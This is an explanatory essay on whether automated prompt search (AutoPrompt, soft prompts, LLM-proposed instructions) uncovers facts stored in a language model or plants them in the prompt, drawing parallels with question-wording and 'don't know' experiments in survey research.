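# Do optimized prompts reveal a model's latent beliefs or manufacture them?

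## What prompt search does and what it is used to find out

Prompt search is an automated procedure that tries many prompts on a language model and keeps those that score best on a chosen target, called optimized prompts. A prompt is whatever the model receives before it answers, usually text but sometimes a set of numerical vectors that stand in for text. Engineers use prompt search to improve a model's work without retraining it. Researchers also use it to measure what a model contains. They reason that a model that fails under one wording may succeed under another, so the best wording gives the fairest measure. But when a search has tried thousands of wordings and one produces the right answer, the model may have contained that answer all along, or the search may have put it into the optimized prompt.

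### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps,

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

To write a reply, software picks a token from the model's probability distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Asking a question doesn't change them. So whatever the model has stored is in its weights, and the only other influences on an answer are the prompt and, when the software draws tokens at random, chance.

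Much of the early work on prompt search used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used this ability to test factual knowledge. They rewrote facts as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ...", and checked which token got the highest probability. They counted the model as knowing the fact if that token was "Florence". The top tokens can have very similar probabilities. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was also born in Florence, BERT gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, with Naples slightly lower.

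The probabilities depend on the exact tokens in the prompt, so two wordings of one question can produce different distributions. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, trace the differences to training. If the training data gave Barack Obama's birthplace in a sentence beginning "The birth place of Barack Obama is", then "Barack Obama was born in" may be a poor query for it. Rewording a prompt can also correct the answer without making the correct answer much more probable. In their example, BERT completes "DirectX is developed by" with Intel (about 35 per cent) ahead of the correct Microsoft (about 11 per cent). Changing "developed" to "created" puts Microsoft first because Intel's probability drops to 10 per cent, while Microsoft's hardly changes.

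Petroni and colleagues concluded that a single hand-written prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording might elicit more of it. Prompt search began largely as an attempt to raise that bound.

### A search for Dante's birthplace

Nearly every prompt search has the same skeleton. Take a set $D$ of examples, each a question $q$ with its right answer $y$. Let $M(q;p)$ be the model's output on $q$ under prompt $p$, and let $s$ be a score, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) writes the score of a prompt as

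$$\hat{S}(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,y) \in D} s(M(q;p), y),$$

and the search looks for the $p$ that makes this average as high as possible. A careful search divides its examples into training data, which guide the choice of new prompts, validation data, which pick the winner, and held-out data, which the search never touches and which serve only to test the result.

Suppose a researcher has three wordings of a prompt and wants to know whether a model has stored Dante's birthplace. Scoring the wordings on Dante would be circular, because any wording that makes "Florence" likely would score well. So the researcher scores them on other people's birthplaces. The answers below are invented for illustration.

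| Wording | Mozart | Marie Curie | Beethoven | Galileo | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ... was born in | Salzburg | Paris | Vienna | Pisa | 2 of 4 |
| ... was a native of | Austria | Poland | Germany | Italy | 0 of 4 |
| ... was born in the city of | Salzburg | Warsaw | Vienna | Pisa | 3 of 4 |

"Native of" fails because its answers, though sensible, don't match the answer key, which lists cities. The search keeps "was born in the city of", and the researcher puts Dante's name in front. If the model answers "Florence", the researcher counts the fact as stored. If it doesn't, the fact may still be stored, and a fourth wording might retrieve it. Jiang and colleagues' simplest method does the same thing on a larger scale. They collected candidate wordings from Wikipedia sentences and from paraphrases, then picked the wording that was most accurate on a separate set of subject-object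 pairs.

The inference to Dante assumes that one person's birthplace tells you nothing about another's. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, spell out this assumption in order to challenge it. If the four names were instead Machiavelli, Botticelli, Donatello and Galileo, a wording like "..., as a true Florentine, was born in" could score three out of four. It would also produce "Florence" for Dante from a model that had never encountered him. The researcher would see the same output whether or not the model had learned where Dante was born.

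### Three ways to search

Real searches generate their own candidates, and they differ mainly in how.

Some replace tokens one at a time. In Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, the prompt for a fact is a template: the subject's name, then five or seven "trigger" tokens that stay the same for every subject, then the blank. The triggers start as placeholders. Testing every token in the vocabulary in every slot would take far too many runs, so the search uses a gradient, which measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and in which direction. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller BERT). The search computes the gradient of the right answer's log probability with respect to the vector in one slot, then multiplies it by the vector $w$ of each token in the vocabulary $V$. That yields a rough estimate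 of what each swap would gain, and the search shortlists the best $k$:

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \text{top-}k_{\,w \in V} \left[ w^{T} \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right].$$

It then runs the model with each shortlisted token on a separate batch of labelled examples, keeps the best token and moves on. At the end it returns the prompt that did best on validation data. These prompts rarely read as English. For example, one prompt for judging film reviews has "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank.

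Gradients require the model's weights, so this search does not work on a model available only through a text interface. It also needs many labelled examples. Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts for each relation, such as place of birth, and split them 80 to 20 between training and development. From the start, they were concerned that the search could cheat by writing common answers into the prompt, so they barred proper nouns, and any token that was a right answer in the training data, from serving as triggers.

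Soft prompts drop the requirement that a prompt consist of words at all. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, give the example of a query for the year someone died: "... performed until his death in ...". It suits the singer Cab Calloway and misfires on the painter Mary Cassatt. If the prompt is a row of adjustable vectors, the search can weaken "performed" and "his" until they no longer insist on the wrong occupation and gender. The method is gradient descent: measure the error, nudge every number in the prompt slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. Zhong and colleagues minimize

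$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D} \log P(o \mid t(s)),$$

where $s$ is a subject such as Mozart, $o$ the right answer (Salzburg) and $t(s)$ the prompt with the subject's name in place. Only the prompt's vectors change, never the weights. Still, the search has to compute gradients through the whole model, so it needs the same full access as token replacement. It also needs a comparable supply of examples; Zhong and colleagues used 800 facts per relation for training and 200 for development.

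A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model it is attached to. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes a prompt of five vectors, or 20,480 numbers, attached to a model with 11 billion weights. This comparison doesn't settle how much of an answer the prompt can carry. By default, the search started from the vectors of the permitted answers, to steer the model towards valid outputs. That is sensible engineering, but it means the prompt starts as a list of possible answers, which matters to anyone using it to find out what the model already held.

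The third approach has a language model write the prompts, in plain language. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, show a model a few input-output pairs and have it propose instructions that could have produced them. They score each proposal on the target model, discard the weak ones and, in one version, ask for variants of the survivors. The score is either the share of right answers or the log probability of the right answer, where the interface reports it. Later searches give the proposing model more to go on:

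- Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, collect the questions a prompt got wrong, have a model describe the faults that could explain the errors, and have it edit the prompt to fix them. They carry the four best prompts into each new round.
- In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), the proposing model receives earlier prompts with their scores. A list of this kind for school arithmetic, in *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), has "The answer is" at 51 and "Let's solve the problem" at 72.
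- Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, feed in the full record of an attempt, including reasoning and error messages, and keep alive prompts that are best on some individual tasks even if they are not best overall.

Pryzant and colleagues call their fault descriptions "gradients". Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that this metaphor does not accurately explain how these searches behave.

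Plain-language search only requires sending text to a model and reading its replies, without access to its weights, so it suits commercial models. It also needs few labelled examples. Zhou and colleagues used five pairs per task to generate their proposals, while *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 to 300 examples, half for revising prompts and half for choosing among them. Some versions don't need right answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) starts from unlabelled questions, and *REprompt* (2026) describes searches that rely only on human preferences or on a model comparing two outputs. Those searches still optimize for whatever the judge prefers.

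A person can also read a plain-language prompt and check it for content that shouldn't be there. Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt for a system that answers questions by looking up documents. It includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, presumably left over from a task in the training data.

### Facts, capabilities and values

Researchers may use prompt search to look for a stored fact, such as where Dante was born. They may instead look for a capability, which is something the model can do repeatedly on new cases. Shin and colleagues searched for prompts that bring out the ability to tell a favourable review from a hostile one, and Agrawal and colleagues worked on competition mathematics. Researchers may also look for a value or opinion, such as whether the model favours a tax on inheritance.

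A prompt search needs a target to maximize. When the search is for a fact, the target is the correct answer. Capabilities can usually be scored against a correct result too, since a sum can be checked and a program can be tested, but there is no answer key for a good essay. Opinions have no correct answer, so the person running the search must choose a target, such as "agree". They could as easily have chosen "disagree", and if both searches succeed, neither result shows which way the model leaned beforehand.

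Even a good answer key can show only that an answer is right, not where it came from. Scoring prompts against the key also favors those that produce true answers, which may differ from what the model has stored. If a model's weights link several famous people to the wrong cities, a search scored on their real birthplaces will discard the wordings that would expose those mistakes.

### Eliciting, inducing and latent belief

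A prompt elicits an answer when the answer depends on information already stored in the model. It induces an answer when the answer depends on information or pressure that the prompt supplies. Zhong and colleagues make much the same distinction between a prompt that learns to recall and one that simply learns. If the model would still answer "Florence" after its weights lost every trace of Dante, the prompt induced the answer; otherwise, the prompt elicited it. Many cases are probably mixed. For example, a prompt that teaches long division supplies the method, but the model's ability to follow instructions comes from its weights.

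A latent belief is a stored state that would guide a model's answers and actions across many situations, whether or not the model states it. Stored information alone is not enough. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may get a birthplace right merely because certain names and places often appeared together in its training text. A prompt that brings out such an association does elicit something stored in the weights. But if the same model answers "Florence" when asked where Dante was born, yet sends the traveller to Ravenna for Dante when asked to plan a tour of poets' birthplaces, then "Florence" was a stored association and not much of a belief.

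There are three competing views of what an optimized prompt does. The first is that it reveals an answer the model had stored but that poorer wordings failed to bring out. The second is that the search supplies the answer by adding to the prompt the information or pressure that produces it. The third is that the model had no settled answer and forms one when asked, from whatever stored associations the wording activates. When Qin and Eisner introduced their soft prompts, they compared querying a model with opinion polling and with finding out what young children know, two fields in which the form of a question was already known to cause problems.

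## How question wording changes survey answers

Survey researchers encountered this problem nearly eighty years before anyone searched for prompts. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked one group of people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and a comparable group whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg published the results in 1941. In the first group, 62 per cent said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 46 per cent of the second group said it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it mean the same thing, so a pollster could honestly have reported either a majority for a ban or no majority, depending on the wording.

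### The split-ballot experiment

In a split-ballot experiment, a survey gives randomly chosen halves of its sample different versions of a question. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, offer a simple way to think about the result. They treat a person's observed answer as the true answer plus the effects of everything that gets in the way. For person $i$ and wording $w$,

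$$Y_i(w) = T_i + e_i(w).$$

Their example is a question about last year's income. A true figure exists, but people may forget their dividends, leave out money they won at the races, or inflate the total to impress the interviewer.

If half A hears wording 1 and half B hears wording 2, the gap between their average answers is

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = (\bar{T}_A - \bar{T}_B) + (\bar{e}_A(1) - \bar{e}_B(2)).$$

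Because chance decides who hears which version, the two halves should be alike in age, politics, knowledge and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The first bracket is therefore zero apart from chance differences, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in twenty. If the gap is much larger than that, the wording must account for most of it.

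The experiment can't show which wording comes closer to the truth, because the subtraction leaves only the difference between the two effects. It also can't show whose answer changed, because each person hears only one version. The model also requires $T_i$ to exist. That is a reasonable assumption for income, but some people may never have had an answer about speeches against democracy for the wording to distort.

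### Forbidden speeches and an imaginary law

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated many of the early experiments in the 1970s. They found that Americans had become much less willing to ban speeches against democracy, but the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" remained. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later traced this gap largely to people without strong views, who tend to answer no to both questions because forbidding the speeches sounds harsh and allowing them sounds like approval.

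Earlier questions can affect answers as much as the wording of the question itself. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters from abroad should be free to come to the United States and send home the news as they saw it. Only 36 per cent said yes when this question came first, compared with 73 per cent when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. People who had just said that American reporters should be admitted found it awkward to refuse Communist ones. Schuman and Presser still found a gap of about 20 points in 1980.

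The order of the answer options also affects responses, though for years the findings looked contradictory. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, grouped the findings by whether people read the options or heard them. When people read the options, every study that found an effect showed it favouring options near the top. When an interviewer read them aloud, the effect nearly always favoured options near the end. Rating scales were an exception, with early options favoured either way. Krosnick argues that tired or uninterested people settle for the first acceptable option they consider properly, which in a spoken list is usually one they have just heard.

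Some people will agree with almost anything. If a survey includes both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", answers to the two should have a strong negative correlation. Krosnick reports that the correlation between such opposites averaged only −0.22 across more than 40 studies. In ten studies, an average of 52 per cent agreed with a statement, while only 42 per cent disagreed with its opposite. This agreement bias can't explain Rugg's result. It would have produced extra yeses to both "forbid" and "allow", making support for a ban look higher under "forbid", but Rugg found that it was lower.

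People also give opinions on things that don't exist. Around 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such act, but about a third took a side. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. When the *Washington Post* repeated the exercise in 1995, 43 per cent offered a view. If the question said that President Clinton or the Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, answers tended to follow party loyalty. When Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a real bill that almost nobody had heard of, about three in ten people gave an opinion. So a confident-sounding answer is poor evidence that a person already had a view. Philip Converse coined the term nonattitudes for such answers in the 1960s.

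### Whether "don't know" hides knowledge

The closest human parallel to searching for prompts that elicit facts from a model is a survey problem that political scientists have long argued over: how to interpret people who answer "don't know" to factual questions about politics. These people may know the answer but need encouragement to give it, in which case a survey that accepts "don't know" understates what the public knows. Or encouragement may produce only guesses, some of which will be right.

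In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, Jeffery Mondak (2000) argued that "don't know" answers can hide knowledge, and he objected to the usual practice of treating them and wrong answers as the same absence of knowledge. If two people are equally unsure which party controls the Senate, and one tends to guess while the other tends to say "don't know", the guesser will score higher over a long quiz without knowing any more. Mondak proposed discouraging "don't know" answers.

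Boudreau and Lupia (2011), in *Political Knowledge*, describe split-ballot experiments that Mondak and his colleagues ran in two surveys, one national and one in Tallahassee. Control groups heard questions beginning "Do you happen to know", and the interviewer accepted a "don't know" and moved on. Other groups heard the same questions with a request for their best guess even if they weren't sure, and they said "don't know" significantly less often. In the national survey, interviewers also went back and pressed people who had said "don't know" for an answer, and Mondak and Belinda Davis found that these answers were right more often than blind guesses would be. In a further analysis, discouraging "don't know" cut men's lead over women in correct answers by about half.

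Pew Research Center (2010) describes "do you happen to know" as a way to reduce the pressure on people answering a factual question. It was warier of listing "or don't you know" among the answers, because someone fairly sure that unemployment was near 10 per cent might choose that option instead.

To settle whether the extra right answers are more than luck, researchers need to know how many right answers luck would produce. Suppose a question has $k$ options, a share $K$ of people know the answer, and a share $G$ guess blindly. Then the share of right answers is $R = K + G/k$ and the share of wrong ones is $W = G(k-1)/k$. Lucky guesses therefore amount to $W/(k-1)$, and subtracting them gives the standard correction for guessing:

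$$K = R - \frac{W}{k-1}.$$

Miller and Orr tried a stronger version of Mondak's remedy in 2008. They gave 965 undergraduates an online quiz of eight questions with three options each, and for one group they removed "don't know". Boudreau and Lupia report the figures in the first two columns below, and the third column applies the correction to those figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Corrected for guessing |
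|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't know" encouraged | 61% | 21% | 50.5% |
| "Don't know" unavailable | 70% | 29% | 55.5% |

Removing the "don't know" option moved 17 in every 100 answers to another option, 9 of them right and 8 wrong. Blind guessing among three options would have given about 6 right and 11 wrong. So there was some hidden knowledge here, though after correcting for guessing the gain is 5 points, not 9. It is harder to tell what kind of knowledge it was, because the totals fit two explanations. Perhaps 5 of the 17 answers came from knowing the answer outright and the other 12 from guessing, with 4 of those guesses correct. Or perhaps all 17 came from ruling out one wrong option and guessing between the other two, which would give 8 or 9 right.

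Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, came to the opposite conclusion. They put three true-or-false statements to 1,006 people in a British telephone survey. Asking for a best guess, instead of inviting people to say they didn't know, cut "don't know" answers from 33 to 9 per cent. Letting people answer "probably true" or "probably false" cut them to 23 per cent, so some people evidently had a hunch they were reluctant to state as fact. But when interviewers pressed those who had first said "don't know", their guesses were statistically no better than chance.

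Boudreau and Lupia object that this conclusion obscures a difference between the items. The pressed answers were at chance on two of the three, but two-thirds were right on the other. By the correction, that would mean a third of those people had known the answer. Alternatively, if that statement happened to be true, agreement bias could produce the same figure even if none of them knew the answer. Three items are too few to decide between these explanations or to support broad conclusions about political knowledge.

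Robert Luskin and John Bullock ran a larger test in 2011, with experiments in two national surveys. Discouraging "don't know" raised scores only slightly on open questions, which people answer in their own words. It raised multiple-choice scores "spuriously", because guessing alone would produce the same gain. They advised people looking for "large caches of hidden knowledge" to look elsewhere, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011). *A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) reports that, in the group Luskin and Bullock discouraged from saying "don't know", correcting for guessing lowered the share of right answers from 60.7 to 47.1 per cent, so more than a fifth of the right answers were lucky if the correction's assumptions hold.

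Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment online. They got Luskin and Bullock's result on a large academic election survey and Google Surveys, but not on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people who said "don't know" were hiding knowledge. Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Brown and Pope think workers there have learned from attention checks and quality controls to avoid mistakes, so they answer only when they are sure. That seems plausible to me, although people weren't randomly assigned to the platform, so its workers may differ from other respondents in other ways.

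Other evidence also favours taking "don't know" at face value, at least for ordinary samples. Jessee (2017) used a statistical model of how people answer whole quizzes and found that a "don't know" indicates less knowledge than a wrong answer does. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people saying "don't know" to a question explained about half the variation in how confident the rest were in their answers. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, the supplement to a paper on measuring knowledge, draws on several of these studies to estimate that roughly 3 per cent of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". Miller and Orr's corrected figures, which came from undergraduates, imply about 9 per cent, which is still a small share.

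### When wrong answers are not blind guesses

The correction relies on the strong assumption that everyone who doesn't know the answer picks at random. Many people are wrong because they believe something false. Boudreau and Lupia describe a quiz about welfare policy on which 67 to 90 per cent of people got each question wrong, and those with the least accurate beliefs were the most confident. If 90 per cent choose a wrong answer to a four-option question and 10 per cent choose the right one, the formula gives the share who know the answer as 10 − 90/3, or minus 20 per cent.

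Guesses can also lean towards the right answer. Shen and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers nine questions on politically charged facts, such as whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. When the survey had no "don't know" option, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the truth suited their party. When the survey offered the option and told people it was fine not to know, the gap fell to 21 points. Shen and colleagues made both changes at once, so they can't attribute the drop to either one alone.

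Right answers became rarer only where they suited the respondent's party. Partisan guessing fits that pattern better than general caution, which should have reduced right answers of every kind. A Democrat who didn't know where Obama was born could still get the question right by choosing the answer a Democrat would like, and the correction would count much of that guessing as knowledge. Some of the workers may still have been holding back things they knew, given what Brown and Pope found on the same platform.

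### Meaning, effort and suggestion

A new wording can change an answer by changing what the question means. Krosnick describes an experiment with an 11-point rating scale, numbered from 0 to 10 in one version and from −5 to +5 in the other. People tended to read the first as measuring how much of something there was, and the second as running from one quality to its opposite. Their ratings shifted, but they were answering different questions, so the shift doesn't imply that anyone was wrong or careless. The "native of" prompt in the Dante example failed for a similar reason, because it produced countries where the answer key had cities.

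Other changes affect how hard people try. According to Krosnick, answering carefully takes four steps: working out what the question means, searching memory, combining what one remembers, and matching the result to an option. People who lack the time or motivation may do each step carelessly. Prior and Lupia (2006), in *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them*, tested this without changing the questions. They gave more than 1,200 members of an internet panel fourteen political questions, normally with 60 seconds for each. Offering a dollar per right answer raised the number correct by 11 per cent, and by 32 per cent among people who followed politics only some of the time. The paid group had no time to look anything up, so the money must have brought out knowledge they already had. Another group had 24 hours and did 18 per cent better, but they could have learned some of the answers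 in that time.

Finally, the wording may suggest an answer. Krosnick notes that some respondents don't search their memory at all and instead look for a clue to a reasonable reply in the question, which then induces their answer. The clue can be as slight as the order of information. People give more weight to whatever a question mentions last, apparently because they assume the researcher put the important part there. More obvious clues don't always work, though. Shen and colleagues told some respondents that "some people believe" the false claim, and dropping that line made no detectable difference to the party gap.

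One way to tell whether a question's wording makes people try harder or suggests an answer is to vary which answer is right. Extra effort should help people whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", but a suggestion pushes them toward the same answer in both cases, so it helps on one question and hurts on the other. Questionnaire designers mix statements with their opposites for this reason.

A single change often does several of these things. Boudreau and Lupia report an experiment by James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, who asked a national sample what office William Rehnquist held. When people answered in their own words, only 12 per cent got credit for identifying him as Chief Justice. Another 30 per cent said he was on the Supreme Court, which the standard scoring counted as wrong. When a second group had to pick the Chief Justice from Rehnquist, Lewis Powell and Byron White, 71 per cent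 chose correctly. Correcting for guessing still leaves at least 56 per cent. Some of the rise comes from the strict scoring of the open question, and some from people recognizing a name they could not place unaided. But Powell and White had both retired by 1993, so a person could also choose Rehnquist just because only his name had been in the news. Gibson and Caldeira concluded that Americans know far more about the court than earlier surveys had suggested. The experiment supports that conclusion, but much less than the full 59-point rise reflects knowledge that the open question missed.

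### From two wordings to thousands

Language models are in one respect easier to study than people. Survey researchers need two groups because someone who has just answered the "forbid" question will remember it when asked the "allow" question. A researcher can ask the same model both questions, each in a fresh session, because answering the first doesn't change the model's weights. Any difference between the answers then comes from the wording or from randomness in how the software picks tokens.

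Trying many wordings and keeping only the best result can mislead. Rugg compared two verbs and published both results. A pollster who tried a thousand versions of a question and published only the one with the most support would be guilty of misconduct, but prompt search selects prompts the same way. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of 20 true-or-false questions, and its answers under each of 1,000 prompts are as random as independent coin tosses. The average prompt scores 10. A given prompt has about a 0.13 per cent chance of scoring 17 or more, so such a score would be remarkable if only two prompts were tried. With 1,000 prompts, there is roughly a 70 per cent chance that at least one scores that high, and the search keeps the highest-scoring prompt.

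The correction for guessing does not work here because it uses the number of wrong answers to estimate how many right answers were lucky, and the search has already discarded the prompts that produced more wrong answers. For a score of 17 out of 20, the formula subtracts the 3 wrong answers and counts 14 questions as known, even if the model guessed on all 20.

A survey also averages over many people, so a phrase that confuses one respondent in a useful direction barely changes the total. A prompt search runs on one model and can settle on a phrase that works only because of a quirk in that model's weights. Testing the winning prompt on held-out data will detect luck, since the coin-tossing prompt would fall back to about 10 out of 20 on new questions. But the test won't detect a hint that also works on the new questions, as the "true Florentine" wording would for any list made up mostly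 of Florentines.

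## The view that better prompts reveal stored knowledge

When a prompt search succeeds, the simplest explanation is that the model had already stored the answer and earlier wordings failed to elicit it. Survey researchers have long had a similar dispute about people whose opinions seem to change between interviews.

### Vague questions and stable opinions

Converse, who coined the term nonattitudes, studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in three interviews. Many changed their answers, and he concluded that they had no real opinions on those issues. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the changes to vague questions. He treated each answer as an opinion plus random error caused by the wording, and found that the error accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Three interviews help distinguish this error from real changes of mind,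 because real changes add up. They should make a person's first answer match the third less well than it matches the second, whereas random error weakens both matches equally. Achen also pointed out that Converse had to revise his questions for members of Congress, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged each person's answers to many questions on one topic, and found stable opinions across broad areas of policy. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel. If person $i$ answers $k$ questions, the average answer is

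$$\bar{Y}_i = T_i + b_i + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{ij},$$

where $T_i$ is the person's opinion, $b_i$ is any bias that affects all the questions alike, and $e_{ij}$ is the random error on question $j$. If the errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Suppose that opinions vary across people with a variance of 1, that the errors have a variance of 1.5, and that there is no shared bias. If nobody changes their mind between two interviews, answers to a single question will correlate at 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40. Averages of ten questions will correlate at 0.87, and averages of thirty at 0.95. The same people look fickle on one question and steady on thirty.

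Averaging more questions doesn't shrink the bias $b_i$. Someone who agrees with everything will agree with all thirty statements in both interviews, and will appear to have a very stable opinion. Achen had some evidence against this explanation. To give liberal answers to both of Converse's civil rights questions, a person had to agree with one and disagree with the other, and the same was true of the questions on foreign aid and isolationism. Yet these two pairs had the highest correlations after correction for error. A bias that pushes everyone equally is harder to spot. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, give the example that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might greatly increase the number of pro-life answers, but people would be just as consistent as before.

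Jenke and King also dispute Achen's explanation. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent gave a different answer the second time, which is what you'd expect if everyone gave their usual answer 87 per cent of the time. In four experiments they repaired flawed questions from a major American election survey, but this made no significant difference to how stable the answers were. They think much of the instability comes from randomness in people, though they agree with Achen that people have real preferences. Their findings weaken Achen's explanation more than his conclusion, since averaging removes independent random error whatever its source.

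### The best wording as a lower bound

For language models, the argument that Jiang and colleagues used to justify prompt search has three steps:

1. If a model completes a fact correctly under some neutral wording, and luck can't explain it, then its weights must encode the fact, because nothing else could have supplied it.
2. A failure under one wording doesn't show that the fact is missing, since the model may have learned it from sentences that looked quite different.
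3. So the share of facts a model gets right under any wording is at most the share it has stored, and the wording with the highest score gives the closest estimate.

Write $A(w)$ for the share of facts the model gets right under wording $w$, $U$ for the share it gets right under at least one wording, and $S$ for the share it has stored. Then

$$A(w) \le \max_{w'} A(w') \le U \le S.$$

The argument gives only a minimum for how many facts a model stores. Shin and colleagues ran their prompt search on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. BERT got 45 per cent of the facts right and RoBERTa got 40 per cent. They warned that this doesn't mean RoBERTa stores fewer facts, and its true total could still be higher than BERT's.

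The first step has a premise hidden in the word "neutral": the prompt must not itself contain or favour the answer. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let $s$ be the probability that the model has stored a fact, before anyone asks. Let $t$ be the chance of a right answer if it has, and $f$ the chance of a right answer if it hasn't. Then

$$P(\text{stored} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)f}.$$

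Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has stored a fact, and a prompt gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time if it has and 2 per cent of the time if it hasn't. A right answer then raises the probability that the fact is stored to 95 per cent. If the prompt hints at the answer strongly enough that the model gets it right half the time without having stored the fact, that probability is only 44 per cent. A search that scores prompts by right answers favours such hints as well as rewordings that help the model produce facts it has stored.

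### What the early searches found

LAMA, a fact test by Petroni and colleagues, became the standard way to test this argument. Its main part covers 41 relations, such as birthplace or native language, with one hand-written prompt and up to 1,000 facts for each. Every answer is a single token.

Jiang and colleagues collected about 40 candidate prompts for each relation from Wikipedia sentences and from paraphrases, which they made by translating a prompt into German and back. They tried both picking the best prompt and combining several, with weights learned from separate training facts. The table gives their results for the smaller BERT. The second column of figures is the average of the accuracies for each distinct answer, so getting one common answer right hundreds of times adds little to a prompt's score.

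| Method | Share of facts right | Each distinct answer counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the relation's commonest answer | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| One hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 22.8% |
| Best single prompt found | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Right under at least one candidate | 52.6% | 38.0% |

Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about sporting positions raised accuracy by 23 points, and replacing "is a subclass of" with "is a type of" raised it by almost as much. These examples support the lower-bound argument well, because a word like "at" seems unlikely to give a model information about who plays in goal. The biggest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the ... religion" with "who converted to". This example is weaker support, because the new wording says something different about a person and may favour religions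 that seek converts.

The results in the right-hand column also weaken the case. The best single prompt gained 3 points on the ordinary count but nothing when every answer counted equally, so it seems to have improved mostly on common answers. This may be partly because Jiang and colleagues chose prompts by the ordinary count. However, the larger BERT gained on both measures, and combining prompts helped both models. The combinations also beat the hand-written prompts on a harder version of LAMA that leaves out easily guessed facts.

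The 52.6 per cent in the last row credits the model with every fact that any candidate prompt brought out, so luck inflates it, as it did the best score among the coin-tossing prompts. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of hitting an unknown answer under each of 40 prompts, it would get 55 per cent of unknown facts right at least once. Lucky hits under real prompts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but 52.6 per cent still has to be reduced somewhat for luck before it can serve as a lower bound on what the model knows.

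The prompts didn't depend on quirks of one network. Prompt combinations that Jiang and colleagues tuned on the larger BERT scored 40.1 per cent on the smaller model, slightly better than combinations tuned there. This is what you'd expect if the prompts were clearer questions, though prompts that favour common answers would transfer just as well.

AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues' token-by-token search, reached 43.3 per cent on LAMA with a single prompt per relation, 9 points above the previous best single prompt. On capital cities it did worse than the hand-written prompt, getting 40 per cent right compared with 74. On musical genres it raised accuracy from under 1 per cent to 55. The hand-written prompt for genres, "plays ... music", was presumably just a bad question, but one of the prompts the search found reads "fireplacemade antique son alto". The search couldn't use answers as trigger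 tokens, which ruled out "jazz" but not "alto". If many of the musicians on the list play jazz, a word that suggests saxophones would work like "true Florentine" in the Dante example. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

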